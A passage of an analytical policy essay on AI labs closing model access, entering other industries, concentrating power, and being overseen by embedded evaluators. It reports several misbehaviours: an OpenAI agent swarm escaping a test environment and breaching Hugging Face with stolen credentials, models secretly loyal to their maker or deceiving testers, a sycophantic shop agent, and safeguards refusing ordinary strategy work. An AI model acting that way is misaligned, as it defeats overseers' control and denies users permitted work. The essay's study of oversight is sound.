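Robots could eventually change this estimate. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, which was released two months earlier. Lifting a frightened patient out of bed is much harder than moving objects in a simulation, but anyone repeating this estimate in 2028 should check the 25% figure first.

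| Industry | What stays scarce | Main obstacle to entry | Demand for the lab's chips | Likely outcome | Guess at the lab's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tools | Customers' records and sales teams | Persuading customers to switch | High, but they pay for the tokens | Product | Over half in coding tools, far less elsewhere |
| Quantitative trading | Speed and strategies that work at scale | Conflicts with API customers | Low for its revenue | Ownership | A few per cent |
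| Drug discovery | Trials and access to doctors | Time and regulatory approval | Low next to the cost of trials | Joint venture or licence | Under 5% |
| Hospital care | Beds, nurses and doctors | Licences and physical work | Moderate | Managed service | 1–2%, as a supplier |

The shares in the last column are guesses for the next five years, and the coding figure assumes that Microsoft counts as a lab.

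### Could a lab enter several industries at once?

A frontier model is useful in all four industries, so a lab might try to enter them all at once. Anthropic has less money available for this than its bank balance suggests, because it has about $440 billion in computing contracts that it can't cancel. Those payments are spread over several years, and revenue will cover much of them. Still, any cash spent on a hospital chain couldn't be spent on the data centres that keep the lab at the frontier. Anthropic could instead buy companies with its own shares, as it did with Coefficient Bio, for as long as investors value those shares highly.

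Limited computing power would make some businesses easier for a lab to combine than others. Trading and drug discovery could both bring in a lot of money per chip, so a lab could run both without turning away many API customers. A large coding business needs far more chips. A lab short of chips would therefore have reason to pick businesses where the model makes a few valuable decisions, and leave high-volume work to its customers.

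Management, the limit Coase identified, is probably the hardest one today. Few executives could supervise a trading desk and a drug trial in the same week. A good AI manager could, because the lab can run as many copies of it as it has chips for. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 could run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents. Fortune (2026) reported that at Andon Labs' shop and café, a lead agent acts as chief executive over other agents that handle purchasing and customers. The lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers. Andon Labs legally employs the shop's staff, so the agent still relies on a company of humans.

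Copies of one AI manager also share its weaknesses, whereas the managers in a human conglomerate are rarely all bad in the same way. If one model ran ten businesses, disasters might well hit several of them at once. In Project Vend, Anthropic's shop experiment, the model got much better at pricing and sourcing goods, but it was so eager to please that some of the staff testing it could still take advantage of it. A supplier who found a trick like that could use it on every company the lab owned.

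Better models should reduce these mistakes, perhaps quickly. They won't remove the need for trials and hospital beds, and regulators will probably keep requiring a named person to take responsibility for patients or trades. But better models could let a small staff at a lab supervise dozens of acquired firms, which would weaken the best reason to think labs will stay out of most industries.

If anyone can rent a good AI manager, the lab has no special advantage, because private-equity firms, existing conglomerates and companies like Skyfall can also use one to improve the businesses they buy, and they already know how to do acquisitions. If an access limit kept the best AI manager inside the lab for several years, the lab would have an advantage in every industry where management is the bottleneck. The 2026 limits were much narrower than that, mostly covering cybersecurity and biology. An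 early warning would be a restricted model making a profit on Andon Labs' test while every model on sale was still losing money.

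## Judge the effect on concentration of power

Checking only whether a lab has absorbed an industry such as law or drug discovery, meaning that it takes more than half of the industry's revenue, could miss a large shift in who holds power. A lab that earned 5% of the profits in every American industry would not have absorbed any of them, but it would make over $150 billion a year, because American companies together make more than $3 trillion a year after tax. By comparison, Apple made $112 billion in its 2025 financial year.

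### Market power, wealth and political power

A company has market power if it can raise prices or offer worse terms without losing many customers. Wealth here means owning the profits. Political power is influence over what governments do, or the ability to make decisions that people outside the company can't refuse. These three don't always go together. The lab with 5% of every industry would be rich but have little market power, since its customers could switch to the companies with the other 95%. A lab would have political power if an army couldn't replace the lab's model, even if the army paid very little for it.

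If a lab closed outside access to its models and ran businesses itself, the most direct effect would be on wealth. A lab that sells access leaves much of the value with its customers (70% in the invented example earlier). If it owned a trading firm and a drug developer instead, their profits would go to its shareholders.

The effect on market power depends on how many other firms have strong models. Korinek and Vipra compare the labs with the online platforms of the early 2000s, which competed at a loss for years until one or a few survivors could charge monopoly prices. AI has some of the same causes, including rising training costs and users who are slow to switch. But one person's use of ChatGPT doesn't make it much more useful to anyone else, whereas platforms grew because users attracted other users. The market for AI is also growing, so either few or many labs could survive.

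A lab can influence who wins in other industries without owning anything there. Korinek and Vipra point out that OpenAI favoured Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley over their competitors by giving them early access to GPT-4. A lab can also cut off its customers' customers. *AI Neutrality* (2026) describes how Anthropic stopped Musk's xAI, a customer of Cursor, from using Anthropic's models through Cursor.

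Customers are safer if they can leave a lab. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites research finding that closed models get 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, even though open models cost about a sixth as much to deploy. That could mean closed models are worth the extra money, or that customers stay out of habit. Narayanan and Kapur expect labs to deliberately make leaving harder by creating switching costs and embedding their systems in customers' businesses.

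The people affected by a model often aren't its customers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), which examines human rights in the European Union, concludes that concentrated power is worst when people can't understand a decision, get it reviewed, negotiate or change providers. A tenant turned down by a lab-owned letting agent can try another, but that won't help much if every agent in town uses the same model.

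### How money becomes political power

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, draws on two economists' explanations of how economic power turns into political power. In 1945, Albert Hirschman argued that a large country could steer trade towards smaller ones and then exploit their dependence. In 2017, Luigi Zingales argued that market power gives a firm the means and the motive to seek political power, which it can use to protect its market.

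South Korea's Samsung group makes chips and phones, builds ships and sells insurance. Courts there found that its heir, Lee Jae-yong, had bribed President Park Geun-hye for help as he took over the group from his father. In 2022 a later president pardoned him, and the government said it did so because the economy needed help, a reason that would have been hard to give for pardoning the head of a smaller company.

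A government can also depend on a supplier for something it can't get elsewhere. During a public quarrel in June 2025, President Trump threatened Musk's government contracts. Musk then threatened to retire SpaceX's Dragon, the only American spacecraft regularly carrying astronauts to the space station at the time. He withdrew the threat within hours, and he depended on the government too, but the United States could not have replaced Dragon quickly.

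An AI lab could have more influence than a rocket company, because officials would use its model to draft policy and analyse intelligence. *Total research transparency would be nice* raises the possibility of secret loyalties, where a company trains a model to favour the company's interests and then sells it to a government or army. Officials with a second supplier could compare the two models' advice.

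### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo worries about a lab that hides its best model from the public as well as from customers. He is writing about AGI, which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive job. In April 2025, he guessed that labs typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to keep it secret for longer, for fear of public backlash and faster competition, while using the system to build even stronger ones.

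Only a few dozen people would then be checking whether the AI was safe. An even smaller group of company leaders and some officials close to the president would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects the company to tell the White House about the project early, because a president who is already involved will see a whistleblower as a traitor.

He thinks the most likely result is an AI that is dangerous in ways this group fails to notice. But his argument about power doesn't depend on the AI being dangerous in this way. If the AI does obey the group, its members could use it to take over the government. They might also keep power for more ordinary reasons, such as fear that the public would put them on trial for risks they had already taken.

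Kokotajlo used to think secrecy was safer, because openness would make competitors race harder. He now believes they are already racing about as hard as they can. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from Soviet spies. He proposes that labs report their best internal test results and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored API access to every model they use internally. He doesn't want labs to publish their weights. He concedes that some bad actors would learn things sooner under his proposal.

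Dozens of companies could see what Mythos did, so the access limits of 2026 did not create this kind of secrecy. The argument becomes relevant if a lab stops needing customers. A lab has to show people what its models can do in order to sell API access, but it could keep this private if it earned its money from trading. A listed company still has to publish its accounts, but nobody could tell from its trading income how good its model was.

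AI research is the internal use that matters most for Kokotajlo's argument, and a lab can do it without taking over other industries. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers disagreed about whether labs would release models that greatly speed up AI research. In 12 interviews, researchers said that a release could help the lab's competitors, and in six they expected labs to hold back for security reasons. Others thought labs would have to release the models because they need money. If income from other industries met that need, takeovers could make it easier for labs to keep such models to themselves.

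### Who would control the combined firm

If a lab came to own businesses in several industries, the people who controlled the lab would control all of those businesses. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares, most of which separate voting rights from rights to profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | 49.9% on most matters | Yes |
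| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders' combined stake is roughly 10% of the company and would fall to 2% once they gave away the 80% they have pledged. They would still keep the share that carries 50.1% of the vote. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's shares. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three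 founders still at the company.

New shares don't dilute the founders' vote, so Anthropic's founders would still have 50.1% of it even if the company bought twenty businesses with stock, the way it bought Coefficient Bio. An ordinary founder who did this would gradually lose control to the businesses' former owners.

The trust is the main check on them. Boards can usually approve an acquisition without a shareholder vote, so directors chosen by the trust could stop Anthropic from buying a hospital chain. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a physicist, and a fifth seat is empty. But Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and he thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than for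 AI safety.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to weigh the public interest against profit. It is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. In a listed company, they need to hold at least 2% of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A client of an Anthropic-owned law firm couldn't bring such a case.

Founder control is common in technology. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, with no trust above him. Anthropic's structure is probably better, and it protects the company from investors who would sacrifice safety for profit. But clients, patients and voters have no say in it, and that would matter more if Anthropic ran hospitals than it does while the company sells access to its models.

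### The case for closing access anyway

Selling a dangerous model to everyone also changes who has power. A gang that can find flaws in hospital software has power over hospitals, because it can attack faster than they can repair their systems. Unrestricted sales also help hostile states copy the model. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to letting a few companies decide who can work at the frontier, but he takes the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously. Korinek and Vipra accept that governments may have to give up some competition if the risks become severe enough. A catastrophe could itself concentrate power, because governments tend to take emergency powers afterward and are slow to give them up.

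Publishing research can also help secret AI projects. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, part of a policy roadmap that Kokotajlo wrote with others, recommends publishing nearly all AI research while keeping the weights secure. It roughly estimates that 67% of new algorithms would leak to secret projects under that plan, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed data centres. It still recommends publishing because it treats bad regulation as the bigger risk.

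Integration might also make some industries less concentrated. Thomson Reuters and RELX have long dominated American legal research, so three labs entering that market would give lawyers more choice. Integration can lower prices too, because the merged firm doesn't charge itself a licence fee.

Conglomerates have also often done badly. Berger and Ofek (1995) found that American companies with several lines of business were worth 13–15% less than a comparable set of specialist firms. Later work weakened this result. Campa and Kedia (2002) found that much of the gap came from existing differences between companies that diversify and those that don't, and Schoar (2002) found that factories in diversified companies were more productive than comparable factories elsewhere. But Schoar also found that a company's existing factories became less productive when it entered a new industry, apparently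 because managers neglected them. A lab would have the same problem unless AI managers solved it. Even an inefficient conglomerate can be politically powerful, as Samsung was.

Preventing labs from choosing their customers could hand the choice to officials, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* calls the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that month an even greater demonstration of power than Anthropic's own sudden rule changes. Law firms have particular reason to worry, because in 2025 President Trump issued orders that restricted several firms' access to federal buildings and threatened their clients' government contracts. Judges struck down the orders that firms challenged, but nine firms made deals with the White House. An official who decided which firms could use the best model could apply the same pressure more quietly.

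This last objection is strong against a government list of approved customers but much weaker against ordinary open sale, where customers don't need approval.

### What would make Altman's promise credible

When asked in July 2026 about labs keeping their best models for themselves, Sam Altman rejected the idea. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, according to Big Technology, and he called concentrated power over AI "a terrifying thing". In September he named this concentration of power as one of the two biggest risks in AI, along with losing control of the technology (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*).

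Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, promises to resist the concentration of power, but the promise is vaguer than it sounds. OpenAI could give everyone its best model through ChatGPT and still close the API, which would leave Harvey with nothing to build on. Altman also allows for an exception, since he says OpenAI might sometimes have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Two months later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners. Its own product, ChatGPT, had to wait too, which is some evidence of good faith.

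A promise becomes credible when breaking it is expensive. OpenAI's contracts could guarantee that API customers get each model no later than its own products, and require OpenAI to pay them if it breaks that promise. OpenAI could also give an outside party the right to enforce it. State attorneys general have had an agreement with OpenAI since October 2025 about how it is run, but one critic told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the agreement to help its stock-market listing.

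For now, the best reason to believe Altman is that OpenAI needs the customers. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser quoted by Willison (2026), argues that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve 100 companies chosen by the government. The same reasoning applies to a lab that would serve only itself, unless a few businesses it owned could pay for the data centres.

### Three outcomes compared

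The earlier contract example shows how access affects clients. A contract is worth 100 when produced with the best model and 85 with the older models outsiders can use, and it costs 20 to produce either way. Suppose also that lawyers without AI can produce a contract worth 100 at a cost of 70.

If several labs compete, either by selling their models or by running their own law firms, the price of a contract falls to about 20. If the integrated labs avoid undercutting each other, or if only one lab has the best model, the price can rise to 35, as before. If the older models are also unavailable, the price can rise to 70, because the client's only alternative is a lawyer without AI.

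| | Open sale by several labs | Closed access, several integrated labs | Closed access, one integrated lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's gain with older models available | 80 | 80 if the labs compete, 65 if not | 65 |
| Client's gain without them | 80 | 80 if the labs compete, 30 if not | 30 |
| Who gets most of the profit from AI | Clients and many firms | Clients, or a few labs if they don't compete | One lab |
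| A government's position | It can change suppliers | It can change suppliers, but all of them want access to stay closed | It depends on one supplier |
| Main danger | Attackers get the model too | Independent firms disappear | Nobody outside can refuse the lab's terms |

In this example, losing the older models costs clients more than losing competition between the labs does. Alderson would pay ten times today's prices for AI, and warns in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that a few labs could take much of that difference if no open-weight models were available. Alderson also acknowledges that faster hardware could make it easier to train a good enough model.

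Some people prefer a single leading lab because it could slow down without fear of being overtaken. *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* accepts this argument but opposes letting the same lab own other stages of production. If separate companies make the chips, train the models and adapt them for use, any of them can refuse to take part in something reckless. The essay is about the supply chain for building AI, but independent customers offer a similar check because they can stop paying. A single leading lab that owned its customers would face neither that check nor pressure from competitors.

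Open sale is therefore the best default for industries like law, where misuse of the model is a small risk. Limiting access to vetted customers of several labs is easier to defend for uses like finding software flaws or designing pathogens. A single integrated lab concentrates power the most of the three options and would be worth accepting only if competition itself seemed likely to cause a catastrophe.

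Evidence about misuse should influence a reader's judgment most. If models already on sale can do the same harm, as Anthropic found with the exploit that led to the June shutdown, closing access to the newest one adds little safety. An attack possible only with the restricted model would be a good reason to close access for that use.

The next indicator is how long the leading lab stays ahead. Anthropic's lead in cybersecurity lasted six months at most. If a lab stayed ahead for more than a year and its lead grew with each new model, the third outcome would become much more likely, even if other labs still sold their models. It would become even more likely if Moonshot and Alibaba also stopped publishing weights.

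Governments can test their dependence on one lab. An army or a tax office could try running its main AI systems on another lab's model for a week. If it can't switch, it already has some of the problems of the single-lab outcome, even if many labs are on the market.

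## Judge the effect on independent oversight

Anyone who can buy access to a model can test it and publish what they find without asking the lab. If a lab keeps its best model for businesses it owns, outsiders can examine that model only if the lab agrees or the law requires it.

### What outsiders learn from a model on sale

Researchers can learn a lot about AI models through ordinary access. The Center for AI Safety used it to measure how much freelance work Fable 5 could do, and Andon Labs used it to observe models from three labs losing money in business. Neither organization needed a lab's permission to publish disappointing results.

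Customers find failures too, partly because they send so many requests. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake once in a million requests. If 100,000 customers each send it 1,000 requests a day, it will make about 100 dangerous mistakes daily, and somebody will probably complain in public. If a lab-owned business sends a million requests a day, the model will make about one such mistake daily, and the people who notice it will work for the lab.

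Other evaluators can also repeat a published test, which catches mistakes and choices that make a model look better. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic argued that labs should compare findings because no single team could think of every useful test. Labs could still exchange unreleased models for testing, but only by agreement.

Customers with ordinary access see the finished product but nothing of how the lab trains it or uses it internally. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could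 not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo, which tests models for deception, adds that the danger often depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

Selling a model to everyone therefore reveals little about what happens inside the lab. If a lab closed its API, the public could no longer scrutinize its models, and the lab's internal use of them would still be mostly hidden. That second problem would probably get worse, since the lab would be using its models more.

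### Five ways outsiders fall behind

The forum post *Model access for third-parties* appeared in mid-2026, while the government's directive was keeping Fable 5 off the market. It covers access for outside safety researchers, auditors and similar groups, but not for the general public, rival labs or governments. Its author expected publicly available models to lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and listed five causes of the gap, starting with the most serious.

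| Source of the gap | What it means | The author's view in mid-2026 | Objection or later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-release | The lab never sells its best model, or sells it only to selected partners | The biggest threat | Fable 5.2 is on general sale; Mythos 5.2 is for vetted users |
| Delay | Insiders get each model first | Delays will grow as governments get involved | GPT-5.6 Sol and Argon each took 13 days to go from limited to general release |
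| Safeguards | The outsiders' version refuses some work | Probably minor | Several researchers had already run into refusals |
| Cost and rate limits | Outsiders can't afford to use the model as heavily | Donors could pay if labs charged no markup | The price of Anthropic's restricted model fell by 68% from April to December |
| Lack of tuning | Outsiders can't train the model for their own tasks | Probably minor | It matters more for studying a model than for using one |

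A delay costs outsiders more if AI progress is speeding up. Let uplift be the number of times faster research goes with AI's help. Outsiders who get models δ months late fall behind by a factor of

Uplift(T) / Uplift(T − δ).

The post uses a forecast from the AI Futures model in which progress accelerates, so a three-month delay puts outsiders further behind over time. In June 2028, insiders would work 2.8 times faster than without AI, and outsiders with that delay about twice as fast. By May 2029, the figures would be 1,700 and 84, a gap of about 20 times. The author concedes that this overstates the problem, since the figures are for software research and outsiders do a lot of other work. The estimate also depends almost entirely on the forecast. If the speedup from AI doubled every six months, the gap would stay at about 1.4 times, so a reader who expects steadier progress has much less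 reason to worry about a short delay.

The author gave roughly a 10% chance that the Mythos generation would be the last that nearly anyone could buy. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.2 have since gone on general sale, which counts against that outcome. A second prediction, still unresolved, was that AI systems better at research than any human would more likely than not stay off general sale until labs had built superintelligence.

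In the comments, one reader asked how labs could keep their revenue growing without selling better models. The author replied that existing models could reach more customers, that a government might pay, or that labs could find other businesses. Another commenter thought labs might use their models "directly for revenue" and rely on outside evaluators' measurements to show their progress. In this version of the takeover scenario, a few invited experts would supply the evidence that now comes from everyone who uses the API.

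The longest argument was about safeguards. Researchers who work on controlling AI agents said cybersecurity safeguards were already "a huge issue" for them, even on Opus 4.8. Someone at the research group Forethought reported that Fable fairly often blocked strategy work with no obvious connection to hacking or biology. Another user had put about two million tokens of interpretability work (the study of a model's internal workings) through Fable without trouble. These are anecdotes from Fable's first weeks on the market, but they suggest that the author understates the problem in saying safeguards hardly matter.

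A trustworthy researcher won't necessarily get past these obstacles. Anthropic chose Project Glasswing's members because they ran critical software, so a small safety group with perfect security would still have been excluded. The author had expected security to be the main hurdle before noticing this.

### Studying a model and using it

One commenter distinguished access to study a model from access to use it. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model deceives people needs to see its raw reasoning, switch off its safeguards and perhaps retrain it. A few people can do this on a modest budget. The ordinary product is mostly enough for a research group that wants the model to write code or check proofs, but the group needs many tokens and access for all its staff.

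An outsider can have one kind of access without the other. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for its evaluation before release, but this didn't necessarily allow METR to use the model to speed up its other research. Conversely, a security company in a trusted-access programme can work with a strong model without learning anything about how the lab trained it.

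Labs that want to look open will find access for study easier to grant than broad access, because a few visiting researchers don't compete with anyone. If a lab then closes its API, those visitors can inspect its best model while the rest of the field works with older ones. Over time this would weaken the inspections too, because evaluators need new tests as models improve, and outside researchers working with older models would invent fewer of them.

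Evaluators may also be reluctant to complain. When a commenter asked whether METR could use Fable without its limits on AI-research tasks, a METR employee said the organisation had made no general public statement about its access, but that always working under those limits would be "pretty bad" for measuring AI research. The post's author thought silence might be sensible, because a lab that gives one group special access doesn't want twenty others asking for it. Another participant was baffled that safety researchers were making the labs' arguments for them. The second view seems stronger, because a lab can easily decline twenty requests, and the public can't judge an evaluation without knowing what the evaluator was allowed to see.

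### Inviting evaluators inside

Labs let evaluators see internal models even before the limits of April 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Such arrangements are the obvious replacement for public testing if a lab stops selling its best model.

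Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require narrow redactions. SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's models, with less access and more limited rights to publish.

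METR published its first big report under this kind of access three weeks later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR accepted free tokens but no payment.

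Customers could not have used the API to find out how Anthropic's private risk report differed from the public one. The public report, released in August, put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read both versions, thought "roughly two" would have told the public more. It also disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

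But the public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good safety reason, but a company would also say it to protect its trade secrets. Outsiders can't repeat METR's analysis in full, whereas they could repeat a test of a publicly available model.

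Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to step aside. But METR has since publicly contradicted Anthropic on a subject the company cares about a great deal, so Gyges's conclusion seems too strong, though METR's main weakness is that Anthropic can end the arrangement.

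### OpenAI's narrower terms

Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request that publication be delayed. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles from September already included time to fix problems before publication.

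| Evaluator | What it examines | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert control, with six staff for four months | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and later its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
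| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.)

The limit on what Transluce can publish matters most for a lab that might stop selling access to its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will examine at least one internal-only model but can publish findings only about released ones. If OpenAI used a model solely to run its own drug company, Transluce could study it for years under these terms without being allowed to tell the public what it found. It would still give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which would provide some oversight. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

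Critics made the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

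Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose credible partners but broke Altman's promise. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire is independent, but an evaluator's independence is less secure when the lab it inspects can buy it.

The most useful right these evaluators negotiated is the right to describe the limits on their work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Transluce, for example, will publish which access requests OpenAI refused. Labs can still withhold evidence, but this right makes it hard for them to do so secretly.

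### The three dismissed researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave few other details publicly.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and the three wrote that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. In their letter, the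 researchers wrote that they feared the company's statements about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly, Chan reported.

Both accounts could be partly right, because an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something the rules forbid. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the policies and the messages, and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) contains only competing statements from the two sides.

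Whoever is right, other OpenAI staff now have a reason to answer questions from METR cautiously or send them to a lawyer. An evaluator can check a cautious answer by testing the model if it is on sale, but if the model is internal, conversations with staff may be the only way to find out what to look for.

### What the law requires for internal models

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is unusual in covering AI developers' internal use of their own models. Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not they sell it. These developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services,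 normally every three months.

The public can't read these summaries, and the law doesn't require an outside audit. The law requires a developer to publish a report on each new model when it makes the model available to a third party. A lab-owned law firm's clients never use the model directly, so the lab could probably serve them without having to publish a report. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in about that much every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026.

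SB 53 also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks when they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. It doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR, so it might not have helped Korbak even if OpenAI's account were wrong.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended act closely follows California's SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of the usual 15 days, and it creates an oversight office in New York's financial regulator. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so anyone relying on either law should check that it still stands.

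The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates models once a company puts them on the market. Its introductory text says that the duties on model developers should not apply to a model used only for internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A lab could probably rely on this exemption if it used an unreleased model only for AI research, but probably not if it used the model to write contracts for European clients. On this reading, using an unreleased model to move into another industry would bring the model under European law.

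The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign agree to assess severe risks throughout a model's life and, with some exceptions, to use independent evaluators. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* noted that evaluators are supposed to get a version with minimal safeguards. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026. Unlike METR, it can demand access to a model and evaluate it without the lab's invitation.

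### When the lab becomes a drug company or a fund

Integration can add oversight. If a lab that sells tokens starts developing medicines, it comes under a drug regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can inspect a drug factory, and a maker that refuses entry can't legally sell what the factory produces. The lab would also have to prove in human trials that each drug was safe and effective, no matter how capable the model that designed it.

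The FDA would learn much less about the model. Its January 2025 draft guidance asks companies to show that an AI model is credible when they use its output to support a claim about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance leaves out drug discovery, the work a lab is most likely to do. That omission is reasonable for protecting patients, since a bad molecule should fail its trials. But a model that can design medicines may also be able to design toxins, and even excellent trial results wouldn't reveal that.

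The FDA learns more about a model when the model is itself the product. A company that sells software for reading scans generally has to describe how the software works and show how well it performs on patients' images. A lab that sold such software to hospitals would therefore face closer questions about its model than a lab that used a far more powerful model to find drugs.

Financial regulators also observe firms from outside. A lab that managed more than about $110 million of other people's money would normally have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose examiners could read its records. If it traded only its own money, the rules for advisers would not apply, though other trading rules would. The SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million for inadequate controls after the firm's software failed, but it had not been monitoring the code beforehand.

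In 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed a rule that would have let its staff inspect trading firms' source code without a subpoena. Firms protested that the code was their most valuable secret, and the commission abandoned the plan in 2020. Inspecting source code would reveal little about a large language model, because the model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights. Examiners would need to test the model, and they would need METR's skills to choose the right tests.

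Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks, and a bank can't remove them for asking unwelcome questions. But they keep most of their findings secret, whereas METR publishes. A lab that owned a bank might have both groups on site. The supervisors could demand the records of a bad loan, and METR could tell the public, with redactions, that the model that approved the loan had started to deceive its testers.

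## Choose limits that do not favour the lab's own businesses

Two limits on access to a dangerous model can stop the same attackers but affect the lab's competitors very differently. Measures to protect those competitors range from only requiring the lab to explain its choices to breaking up the lab.

### Published criteria and a right of appeal

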